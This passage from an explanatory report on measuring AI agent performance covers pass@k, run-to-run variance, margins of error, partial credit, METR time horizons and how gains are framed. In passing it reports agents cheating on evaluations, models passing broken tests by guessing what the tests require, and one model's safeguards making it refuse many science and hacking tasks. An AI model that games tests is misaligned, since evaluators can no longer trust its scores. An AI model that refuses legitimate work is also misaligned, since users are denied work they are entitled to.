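where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The first formula subtracts the share of choices that contain only failures, and the second gives the share that contain only successes. The evaluator then averages the results over all tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in 3 of 10 runs. There are 45 ways to choose two of those runs. Both fail in 21 of them, so pass@2 is 24/45, or 53%. Both succeed in 3, so pass^2 is 3/45, or 7%. Squaring the observed 30% would give 9%, and on average this shortcut makes pass^2 look better than it is.

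The two measures separate models with the same single-run rate but different reliability. Suppose model A has a 70% chance of completing any task on each attempt, while model B always completes the same 70% of tasks and never completes the rest. Both score 70% on pass@1. Over five attempts per task, A should complete on average 99.8% of tasks at least once (1 − 0.3⁵) and 16.8% every time (0.7⁵). For B, both figures are 70%. As *Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out, an evaluation that doesn't measure variation between runs can't distinguish such models.

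Real agents fall between A and B. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, had models attempt 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 had a single-run rate of 66.5% and completed 47.5% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. If it were like model A, it would have completed almost none of them every time (0.03%), so it evidently does many of the tasks dependably. Kimi K3 was 9 points behind on single attempts, at 57.4%, but it completed 17.6% of the tasks every time. This inconsistency may partly come from the simulated customer, which is also a model and can word its replies differently in each run.

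OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-6 Astra allow a similar check. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had had a 55.9% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would have solved about 96% within four. Most of its failures were therefore on tasks it failed in all four attempts, and more attempts wouldn't have helped much.

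pass@k can only rise as k increases, and pass^k can only fall, so neither figure means much unless the evaluator gives k. As with multiple submissions, a high pass@k is useful only to someone who can recognise the successful attempt.

### How much identical runs differ

An agent's completion rate can stay steady across runs while its results on individual tasks change a lot. Yang and colleagues ran their agent six times on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, and it solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the tasks in each run. But it solved 32.7% of them at least once, so the tasks it solved often differed from run to run.

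*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) is the largest study of this kind on coding agents. It reports 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, using three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2), each in two harnesses and at two temperatures. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of each token is. Each of the 12 configurations was run ten times on all 500 tasks.

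The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across configurations. DeepSWE-preview scored between 28.8% and 32.4% in one harness. At temperature 0, which should in theory make a model give the same output every time, Qwen3-32B still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% in the other harness. The servers that run these models do many calculations in parallel, and tiny rounding differences can change which token has the highest probability.

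One different word can then change the rest of the run. In a task about Django's page-numbering code, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for the first 93 tokens. Then the model planned to search for a particular class in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

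Differences can be even larger on a single long task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of work in business software, reports that three runs of one model on the same task earned between 0% and 67.9% of the available credit, although the environment started in the same state each time.

The range of 2.2 to 6.0 points compares the best of ten runs with the worst, so it overstates the difference to expect between any two runs. The median standard deviation in the study was 1.5 points, which means two single runs of the same agent would fall within about 4 points of each other 95% of the time. A lead of 2 or 3 points based on one run per model is therefore weak evidence that one model is better. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points would require about 9 runs of each agent, and a difference of 1 point would require 36.

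These numbers may not carry over to the best current models. The three models in the study solved between about 16% and 64% of the tasks, and a model that passes nearly every task has less room to vary. On the other hand, the study's harnesses never summarised old messages, though many products do, and its tasks were fairly short, so small differences had less time to grow.

### The luck of the run and the choice of tasks

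Running a benchmark again and again shows how well an agent does on those particular tasks. Most people want to know how well it would do on other tasks of the same kind, and for that they also have to consider which tasks the makers happened to pick. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool and separates the two kinds of uncertainty:

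variance of the score = (V + W/K) / n

Here n is the number of tasks and K is the number of runs per task. V measures how much the agent's true success rate differs from task to task, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. Adding runs per task shrinks W/K but leaves V unchanged, and only adding tasks reduces the contribution of both terms.

With one run per task, the formula for estimating the standard error reduces to √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives the margin for a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true rate in about 95% of such evaluations. For 70 tasks and a score of 30%, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/70), or 5.5 points, so the margin is about 11 points either way, and the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 41%.

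Claude Opus 5 scored 30.0% on the 70 tasks of Terminal-Bench-Science, which ran each task three times. How much the repeated runs narrow the margin of error depends on the agent. If Opus 5 had a 30% chance of solving each task, like model A, the margin would fall to about 6 points. If it always solved the same 21 tasks, like model B, the two extra runs would add no information and the margin would stay at 11 points.

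Miller works through a case between these extremes, in which success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Applied to 70 tasks, his assumptions give these margins:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1 | 70 | ±11.7 points |
| 70 | 4 | 280 | ±8.3 points |
| 70 | 10 | 700 | ±7.4 points |
| 70 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ±6.8 points |
| 280 | 1 | 280 | ±5.9 points |

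In this example, running 280 tasks once each is more informative than running 70 tasks any number of times. But new tasks cost far more than new runs, which is probably why many benchmarks have fewer than 100 tasks and evaluators run each one several times instead.

Counting repeated runs as separate tasks makes the margin of error much too small. Opus 5's 66.5% on the business tasks comes from 10,140 runs, and treating them as independent would give a margin of 0.9 points. Li and colleagues instead calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, each with all 20 of its runs. Their standard error of 1.9 points implies a margin of 3.7 points, about four times as large.

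Related tasks cause the same problem. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions are about the same passage, the usual formula gave a standard error one-third of the correct size. The 196 stages of SlopCodeBench come from only 36 problems, so they provide less information than 196 unrelated tasks would.

Even a correct margin of error applies only to tasks that would have passed the benchmark's selection process. Benchmark makers don't draw tasks at random from all the work in a field. Terminal-Bench-Science deliberately chose hard ones, and no formula for sampling error can correct for that.

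### Comparing models task by task

A hard task lowers every model's score, so when two models attempt the same tasks, much of the uncertainty from the choice of tasks cancels out. Evaluators get this benefit only if they compare the models task by task, rather than subtracting one average from the other and combining the two margins of error.

Suppose model A completes 21 of 70 tasks (30%) and model B completes 28 (40%), with one run each. These totals are compatible with very different results on individual tasks:

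| | Both complete | Only A completes | Only B completes | Neither completes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 21 | 0 | 7 | 42 |
| Case 2 | 11 | 10 | 17 | 32 |

An evaluator who compares only the totals gets a margin of error of 16 points on B's 10-point lead, so the lead could easily be luck. Miller's paired method uses the difference on each task. Its margin is 7 points in case 1, so B is very probably better, and 14 points in case 2, so the lead could still be chance.

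McNemar's test gives the same answer and is easier to picture, because it uses only the tasks on which the models differ. If the models were equally good, each of those tasks would be like a coin toss. Seven tosses would all land the same way, heads or tails, 1.6% of the time, while 27 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 17 to 10 25% of the time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses this test with a stricter measure, which is whether an agent goes from completing a task sometimes to completing it in every run.

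On Terminal-Bench-Science, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.4% and Claude Fable 5 scored 21.4%. This difference of two successes in 210 runs is too small to justify ranking one model above the other, whatever the results on individual tasks.

Paired comparison also requires that both models attempted the same tasks and were graded the same way. Published scores often don't meet this condition, even when they are reported under the same benchmark name.

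### Partial credit on OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on long tasks in ordinary computer programs. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent must file an expense claim. It has to read the company's policy, find the right amounts among receipts, emails and bank records, fill in an old-fashioned web form, and notice when a new email changes what it should claim.

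The benchmark checks the result of each task against about 27 checkpoints on average and reports two scores. Full completion, which the benchmark calls "binary", is the share of tasks on which the agent earned full credit. The partial score is the average credit per task. *RSIAgent* (2026) writes them as

Full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

Partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

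where sᵢ is the credit for task i, from 0 to 1, and N is the number of tasks. An agent that meets 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints adds 0.96 to the second sum and nothing to the first.

In June 2026, the best full-completion score was 20.6%, by Claude Opus 4.8. In September, OpenAI reported a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Because the two scores measure different things, they don't show that agents went from completing a fifth of these jobs to almost three-quarters in three months.

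| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | All 108, June version |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | All 108, June version |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | All 108, June version |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | Offline subset of 82, August version |

Subtracting 20.6 from 72.6 is therefore meaningless. Comparing the two partial scores is better, but Astra ran on a later version of the benchmark and only on the tasks that work without internet access. The fairest comparison available is in OpenAI's own table, where Claude Opus 5 has a partial score of 70.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol has 65.7% on the same subset. Astra scores higher than both, though its 2.4-point lead over Opus 5 on 82 tasks is small.

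There is also no reliable way to convert Astra's partial score into a completion rate. Steel.dev, which collects benchmark results, lists the agent Sai with a partial score of 73.0%, almost the same as Astra's, and a full completion rate of 28.25%. It lists Claude Fable 5.1 with a partial score of 77.9% and a full completion rate of 41.7%, on tasks and grading that Anthropic had modified. Both results come from the companies that made the systems. If they are roughly right, a partial score about five points higher can accompany a full completion rate about 13 points higher.

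Partial credit and full completion can rank models differently. GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Opus 4.7 but finished fewer tasks. Partial credit is useful for tracking progress on hard tasks, because it distinguishes an agent that nearly succeeded from one that did nothing. Full completion is the right figure for claims about finished work, because an employee whose expense claim never went through hasn't been reimbursed, however many boxes the agent filled in correctly.

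### Refusals, crashes and time limits

Some attempts end without an ordinary pass or fail because the agent refuses the task, the evaluator's computer crashes, or time runs out. The evaluator can count such an attempt as a failure, leave it out, or run it again, and each choice gives a different rate. METR faced a similar problem with runs in which the agent cheated.

On the August version of OSWorld 2.0, *RSIAgent* gives both of the systems it compares a zero on a task whose setup failed. This makes both scores slightly too low, by at most 1.2 points because the task is one of 82. The comparison is still fair because both systems are treated the same way.

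Refusals can matter far more. Claude Fable 5.1 has safeguards that often stop it on tasks related to biology or hacking, and another model can then take over as a fallback. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 drops from 85.0% to 79.0% if runs with a fallback count as failures.

On SRE Bench, a fallback model stepped in on 195 of 262 runs. The published rates imply 60 successes in total, 28 of them by Fable 5.1 alone. This allows three different completion rates:

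- 22.9% for the combination of models that a customer would get (60 of 262)
- 10.7% for Fable 5.1 if a refusal is a failure (28 of 262)
- 41.8% for Fable 5.1 on the runs it finished by itself (28 of 67)

The last figure isn't a fair estimate of the model's ability on the whole benchmark, because the 67 runs that didn't trigger the safeguards may have been easier or harder than the others. An evaluator has to run the underlying model without the safeguards to find out what it can do. Claude Mythos 5 has the same weights as the earlier Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. R&D World (2026) lists it at 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 84.3% for Fable 5.

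OpenAI's table for the Astra launch handles refusals in several ways. It leaves Fable out of three science benchmarks because Fable refused most of the questions. On a health benchmark, Opus 5 answers when Fable 5.1 refuses. On a hacking benchmark, the scores listed for Fable come from Mythos. Each choice is defensible and disclosed in the footnotes, but the Fable columns mix results from different systems.

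Runs that reach a time or turn limit usually count as failures, which is reasonable if the limit reflects how people will use the agent. OpenAI considers the 300-turn limit on its test of recent browser vulnerabilities unrealistic. Sol scored 5.5% under that limit and 11.5% at similar settings when fewer of its runs reached the limits.

The best rule for counting refusals and crashes depends on what the score is meant to measure. A customer who needs the work done should count a refusal as a failure. If the evaluator's equipment crashes and the agent didn't cause it, rerunning the task makes more sense, because the crash is little evidence of the agent's ability. Evaluators should choose the rule before they see the results, so that they can't pick whichever denominator favours their model.

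### Easy and hard tasks count the same

A completion rate normally gives every task the same weight, so it can hide large differences between kinds of work. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 32.1% on the business tasks, but it completed 68.6% of the retail tasks and 8.3% of the car insurance tasks.

Completion rates also depend on task length. In the June results for OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in that comparison completed any task longer than 163 minutes. A later model could therefore score much higher overall by getting better at short tasks, while still failing every long one.

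Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks that take a person five minutes each and two that take ten hours each. An agent that completes only the ten short tasks scores 83%, but those tasks make up just 4% of the total working time. Weighting tasks by length would lower the agent's score to 4%, which better reflects how much work it saves. But the two long tasks would then account for 96% of the score, so its margin of error would be very large.

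## Turning completion rates into time horizons

METR's time horizon expresses a model's results as a task length, measured by the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and noted that agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any single step. If that is right, a task's length should strongly predict whether an agent can complete it.

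### How METR calculates a horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that a task typically gets about four human attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which limits the influence of one very slow person. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

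METR had no usable measurements of human completion time for 29% of the tasks, sometimes because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate. METR thinks its human times are probably too long overall, because the people it hires know less about the task than people who do such work every day. On the hardest tasks, leaving out failed attempts may instead make the times too short, since the people who gave up might have needed the longest.

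The second step is to run the model, normally six times per task, and mark each run as a success or a failure. Some tasks produce a continuous score, so METR needs a passing mark. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the mark for RE-Bench, a group of machine-learning research tasks that all count as eight hours long. An agent passes if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

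METR then fits a curve to the results, using logistic regression:

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log₂h − log₂t)))

Here t is the task's human time, and METR estimates h and β for each model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the formula gives 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. β measures how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by exp(−β).

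The suite contains groups of similar tasks. METR gives each task in a large group less weight, so a group of nine counts about as much as three unrelated tasks. This limits the problem of related tasks that Miller found in other benchmarks.

The formula uses the logarithm of human time, so it treats the step from 5 to 10 minutes as equal to the step from 5 to 10 hours. Nguyen and Fithian's critique is mainly about this assumption.

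### The 50% and 80% horizons

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. At 80%, the odds of success are 4 to 1, so

β(log₂h − log₂t) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

and the 80% horizon is

t₈₀ = h × 2^(−1.39/β)

The 50% and 80% horizons are further apart when the curve is shallower. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original task suite, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The first figure is 10.7 times the second, or 3.42 doublings, so β is 1.39/3.42, about 0.4. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third.

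Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, had horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, as *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) reports. That gives a β of about 0.7, so each doubling of task length cuts its odds roughly in half. Putting both models' numbers into METR's formula gives these predicted success rates:

| Human time for the task | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
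| 5 minutes | 92% | 91% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 71% |
| 4 hours | 19% | 53% |
| 16 hours | 6% | 33% |

Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is almost five times as long, but the table shows hardly any predicted improvement on tasks of 15 minutes or less. Someone who wants an agent for short, routine jobs would therefore learn little from the 50% horizon.

The 80% figure is more relevant to someone who can't easily check the agent's work, and even 80% is a low standard for many jobs. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result a lot. The result would also depend heavily on the choice of curve. For Opus 4.5, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 7 seconds.

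The half-life in the title of the 2025 paper refers to a different curve, P = 2^(−t/h), which follows if an agent has the same chance of going wrong in every minute of human working time. With the same 50% horizon, Opus 4.5's 99% horizon would be about 4 minutes on this curve, and the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. That ratio was about a quarter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and less than a tenth for Opus 4.5, so the curve fits the newer model poorly.

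The choice of curve matters less near the middle of the data. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both kinds of curve to models' results on a set of mathematical programming puzzles. The two curves ranked the models almost identically and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper treats such horizons as summaries of performance on one benchmark, dependent on the human baseline and the mix of tasks, rather than as fixed properties of a model.

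### Common misreadings

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the tasks take a person, not how long an agent can work before it breaks down. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and need to look up less.

A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Other models are similarly consistent. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if runs were independent and the fitted curves were right, all of a model's runs on a given task would agree about 60% of the time, but they agreed 83% of the time. So a lot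 of what makes a particular task easy or hard for an agent isn't reflected in how long it takes a person.

A set of short tasks does not add up to a long time horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split the work. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

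A horizon also applies only to work like the tasks in the suite, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Even in software, the horizon is based on how long the work takes a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and an experienced team member might finish the same job much faster. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents' horizons on AI companies' own work are far shorter than the benchmark suggests.

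### How fast the horizon has grown

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates for a series of leading models. GPT-3.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 30 seconds, GPT-4 about 4 minutes, o1 about 40 minutes and GPT-5 about 3 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours.

METR estimates the doubling time by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. In March 2025 it found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent models have improved faster, but the estimate of how much faster depends on the tasks.

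In January 2026, METR replaced its original task suite with Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the description or human completion time of 53 others, often because a task was confusing or easy to cheat on. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models.

| | Original suite | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| GPT-4, version 1106 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
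| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new suite lowered the estimates for the older models and raised those for the newer ones, so the line became steeper. On the original suite, GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as that version of GPT-4's. On TH1.1 it was 59 times as long. The trend since 2024 changed from roughly a tenfold increase per year to a seventeenfold one, although the models were the same or nearly so. (The trend since 2019 hardly moved, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models.)

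METR also switched to different software for running the agents, but this had only a small effect. METR attributes most of the change to chance and to the new tasks, which it thinks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It considers the new suite better overall, which seems reasonable because the suite has more long tasks and fewer faulty ones. But a doubling time is evidently less certain than one might assume from a figure like "89 days".

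Adding more long tasks made individual estimates more precise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 narrowed from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729. But only five of the 31 long tasks had times measured from human runs, compared with six of the 14 in the original suite. The other times were estimates. If METR overestimated every human time by half, every horizon would be too long by half, but the doubling time would stay the same. If it overestimated only the long tasks, the newest models' horizons would be too long and progress would look faster than it was.

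Two months later, METR found a mistake in its regularization, a setting often included in logistic regression to keep the fitted curve from becoming too extreme. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a METR research note by Alexander Barry, reports that the correction changed recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. The figures in the table predate the correction.

Barry also fitted the curves with a single slope, β, for all models, and this predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's usual method. With a single β, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model. The very large gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons may therefore come partly from estimating its slope separately on too little data.

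By then the suite had few tasks left that the best models failed. METR needs both successes and failures to estimate where the curve crosses 50%, and without enough failures on long tasks it can't put a firm upper limit on the horizon. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to Lee, David Rein of METR stressed that the estimate was very noisy. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artifact.

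Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, didn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally either, though she works at METR. She still thought it made her January forecast look much too conservative. She had expected the best horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval, it would be roughly level with Opus 4.5's, so her conclusion depends on the true value not being near the bottom.

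In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with that suite. Naam's essay puts the model's 80% horizon at about 4 hours, up from 27 minutes for Opus 4.5, though the two figures come from different suites. In June, cheating made it impossible to determine GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon precisely.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the new version of the task suite that METR published on 20 November 2026. The new suite includes tasks that should take people far longer than those in the old one, as well as more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially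 but that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

The 16-hour warning was about the old suite, so it doesn't automatically apply to the new one. The earlier estimates are useful mainly as history, and combining an old horizon with a new one would not give a reliable growth rate. The change from the original suite to TH1.1 was smaller than this one, yet it altered the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth.

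### Whether every doubling is equally hard

On METR's chart, a rise in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks of TH1.1 and found that the first rise was much easier for the models than the second.

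METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian kept the rest of the formula but let the data determine the shape of that relationship:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = α − βf(log₂t)

α is a model's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty for an AI. β is the same for every model. If f is a straight line, this becomes METR's formula with a shared slope. The researchers used a spline instead, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, and required only that it never fall as tasks get longer.

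The resulting curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were barely harder for an AI, and close to a straight line elsewhere.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that difficulty didn't rise at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model slightly too weak for those tasks would have a horizon of just under 2 minutes, and a slightly stronger one would have a horizon of just over 30. A tiny gain in ability would have multiplied the horizon by 15, which is almost four doublings. On METR's original trend of one doubling every seven months, that would look like more than two years of progress. The real curve rises a little, so the distortion is smaller, but Nguyen and Fithian find that a model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon on tasks of any length.

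A more flexible curve can always fit existing data more closely, so the researchers also tested how well the spline predicted new results. They fitted it to about four-fifths of the groups of related tasks, predicted success on the rest, and repeated this until they had tested every group. The shared-slope version of METR's method had already beaten the original on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy, and the spline beat the shared-slope version on all 12. A second, more elaborate model, which also allows for differences between tasks of the same length and for the tendency of repeated runs to agree, beat the shared-slope version on all 12 as well.

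Much of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For some of these models, the new horizon estimates fell outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. Most individual models didn't have enough data to show that the new method was better, so the case for it depends on pooling all 26. For the strongest models, the methods gave almost the same curves. The critique therefore changes the middle of METR's chart much more than its most recent part. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially.

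*BRIDGE* (2026) found that a straight line through the logarithm of human time explained 81% of the variation in task difficulty on METR's tasks. This is compatible with the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, because METR's tasks range from a few seconds to about 30 hours, and a line can fit well over such a wide range even if one stretch is flat. Nguyen and Fithian also find that human time predicts difficulty well overall. The flat stretch is more of a problem when *BRIDGE* uses the line to estimate human times for other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. Where tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for an AI, we can't tell from their difficulty how long a person would need.

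METR had already looked into some of this. In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues noted that success rates jumped between tasks of under a minute and longer ones, which come from different collections, but they judged the fit fairly good. Barry also tried splines, but they didn't beat the shared-slope method. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because he gave each model its own curve, while their method combines the evidence from all the models.

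METR also found that an exponential fitted the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, and it found no sign that growth was slowing. This is good evidence that horizons have risen exponentially over time. It doesn't show whether each doubling requires the same gain in ability, because horizons could double on a regular schedule even if some doublings were much easier than others.

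Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' abilities, α, directly. After they rescaled these to fit METR's axis, the values matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match), and more closely than the researchers' own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how much models have improved at its tasks, even where the minutes and hours on the axis are somewhat wrong.

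Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, doubts that any existing measure can show whether one improvement is bigger than another. No AI score has a unit that always represents the same increase in capability, the way a degree Celsius always represents the same increase in temperature. This objection also applies to plotting α, because equal steps in α mean equal changes in the log-odds of success on METR's tasks, and those changes needn't be equally useful.

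The shape of f beyond 30 hours is also unknown. Nguyen and Fithian warn that it could have another flat stretch there, or an unusually steep one. If difficulty levelled off between 50 and 200 hours, for example, a small improvement could quadruple the horizon, while on a steep stretch real progress could barely raise it. They recommend publishing a plot of difficulty against human time alongside the horizons, so readers can see which is happening.

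## How rapid gains are reported

Completion rates raise a similar problem of scale, because people can describe the same gain in several ways that sound very different. For example, OpenAI reports that frontier models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

### Four ways to express one gain

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
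| Points | 80.3 − 23.3 | 57 points more | Out of 100 such tasks, how many more does the agent complete? |
| Successes | 80.3 / 23.3 | 3.4 times as many | How much more finished work comes from the same number of attempts? |
| Failures | 76.7 / 19.7 | Fewer by a factor of 3.9 | How much less work is left over for people? |
| Odds | (80.3 / 19.7) / (23.3 / 76.7) | 13 times as high | How far has the model moved on a scale without a ceiling? |

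The odds rose from 0.30 to 4.1. This 13-fold increase is the product of the two ratios above it in the table.

All four figures are correct, and which is most useful depends on the reader. A company that gives an agent 1,000 bugs like these would get 803 passing fixes instead of 233, and have 197 bugs left over instead of 767. But having fewer left over saves work only if the company can tell which fixes failed. Otherwise, its programmers still have to check all 1,000.

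The choice of measure can also make a small gain sound large. A rise from 1% to 4% is only 3 percentage points, but it means four times as many successes. A rise from 96% to 99% is also 3 points, and it cuts failures to a quarter. The odds of success go up about fourfold in both cases.

Near the ceiling, the same improvement in odds adds fewer and fewer points. This table shows what happens when a model's odds of success repeatedly increase fourfold:

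| Odds of success | Completion rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 5.9% | – |
| 1 to 4 | 20.0% | 14.1 points |
| 1 to 1 | 50.0% | 30.0 points |
| 4 to 1 | 80.0% | 30.0 points |
| 16 to 1 | 94.1% | 14.1 points |
| 64 to 1 | 98.5% | 4.3 points |

When the odds of success grow at a steady rate, the score in percentage points rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. SWE-Bench Pro scores passed through the middle of the range, where they rise fastest. Extending the trend in points is unreliable for the same reason. Another eight months at the same pace would bring the score to an impossible 137%, while another 13-fold increase in the odds would bring it to 98%.

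Odds can also mislead when completion rates are close to 100%. On 731 tasks, a rise from 98% to 99% doubles the odds but changes only about seven results, so a few faulty tests could cause or prevent the rise. Benchmarks also mix easy and hard tasks, so steady improvement may not multiply the overall odds by the same factor each time.

### How broken tasks distort the end of the curve

OpenAI's audit found that about 30% of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken. If so, the sound tasks can contribute at most 70 points, so at least 10.3 of the 80.3 points came from tasks the audit called broken. These figures depend on the audit's estimate, so the table also gives the results for the lower and higher figures from OpenAI's two reviews.

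| Share of tasks broken | Most points from sound tasks | Fewest points from broken tasks | Smallest share of broken tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.4% | 72.6 | 7.7 | 28% |
| 30% | 70.0 | 10.3 | 34% |
| 34.1% | 65.9 | 14.4 | 42% |

These figures are minimums, reached only if the model passed every sound task. If it passed 90% of them, 63 points came from sound tasks and 17.3 from broken ones.

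Some passes on broken tasks come from weak tests or lucky guesses, but others are deserved. If a test accepts only one of several reasonable solutions, an agent that happens to choose it has still fixed the bug. So the 10.3 points aren't necessarily undeserved, but they are poor evidence of ability.

But the flaws can't explain most of the rise. If 30% of the tasks are broken, as estimated above, the model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 72% of the sound tasks, even if it passed every broken one. The model that scored 23.3% passed at most 33% of them. Scores on the sound tasks therefore rose by at least 39 points, though this doesn't show whether the cause was better models, a better setup or memorised answers.

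The distortion is worst at the end of the curve. Suppose the model at 80.3% passed 95% of the sound tasks and 46% of the broken ones. Then broken tasks accounted for 16.2 of its 19.7 points of failure, and better programming on sound tasks could add only 3.5 points. A new model that improved only on sound tasks would seem to stall at about 84%, while one that was better at guessing what the tests required could score higher. Claude Opus 5's 99.4% on the repaired version of the benchmark is compatible with this.

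### What changes besides the model

A series of scores describes progress in models only if the tasks, grader, harness and budget stay the same, and if newer models are no more likely to have seen the answers. The SWE-Bench Pro scores don't meet these conditions. Scale Labs lists the following results for the public tasks:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
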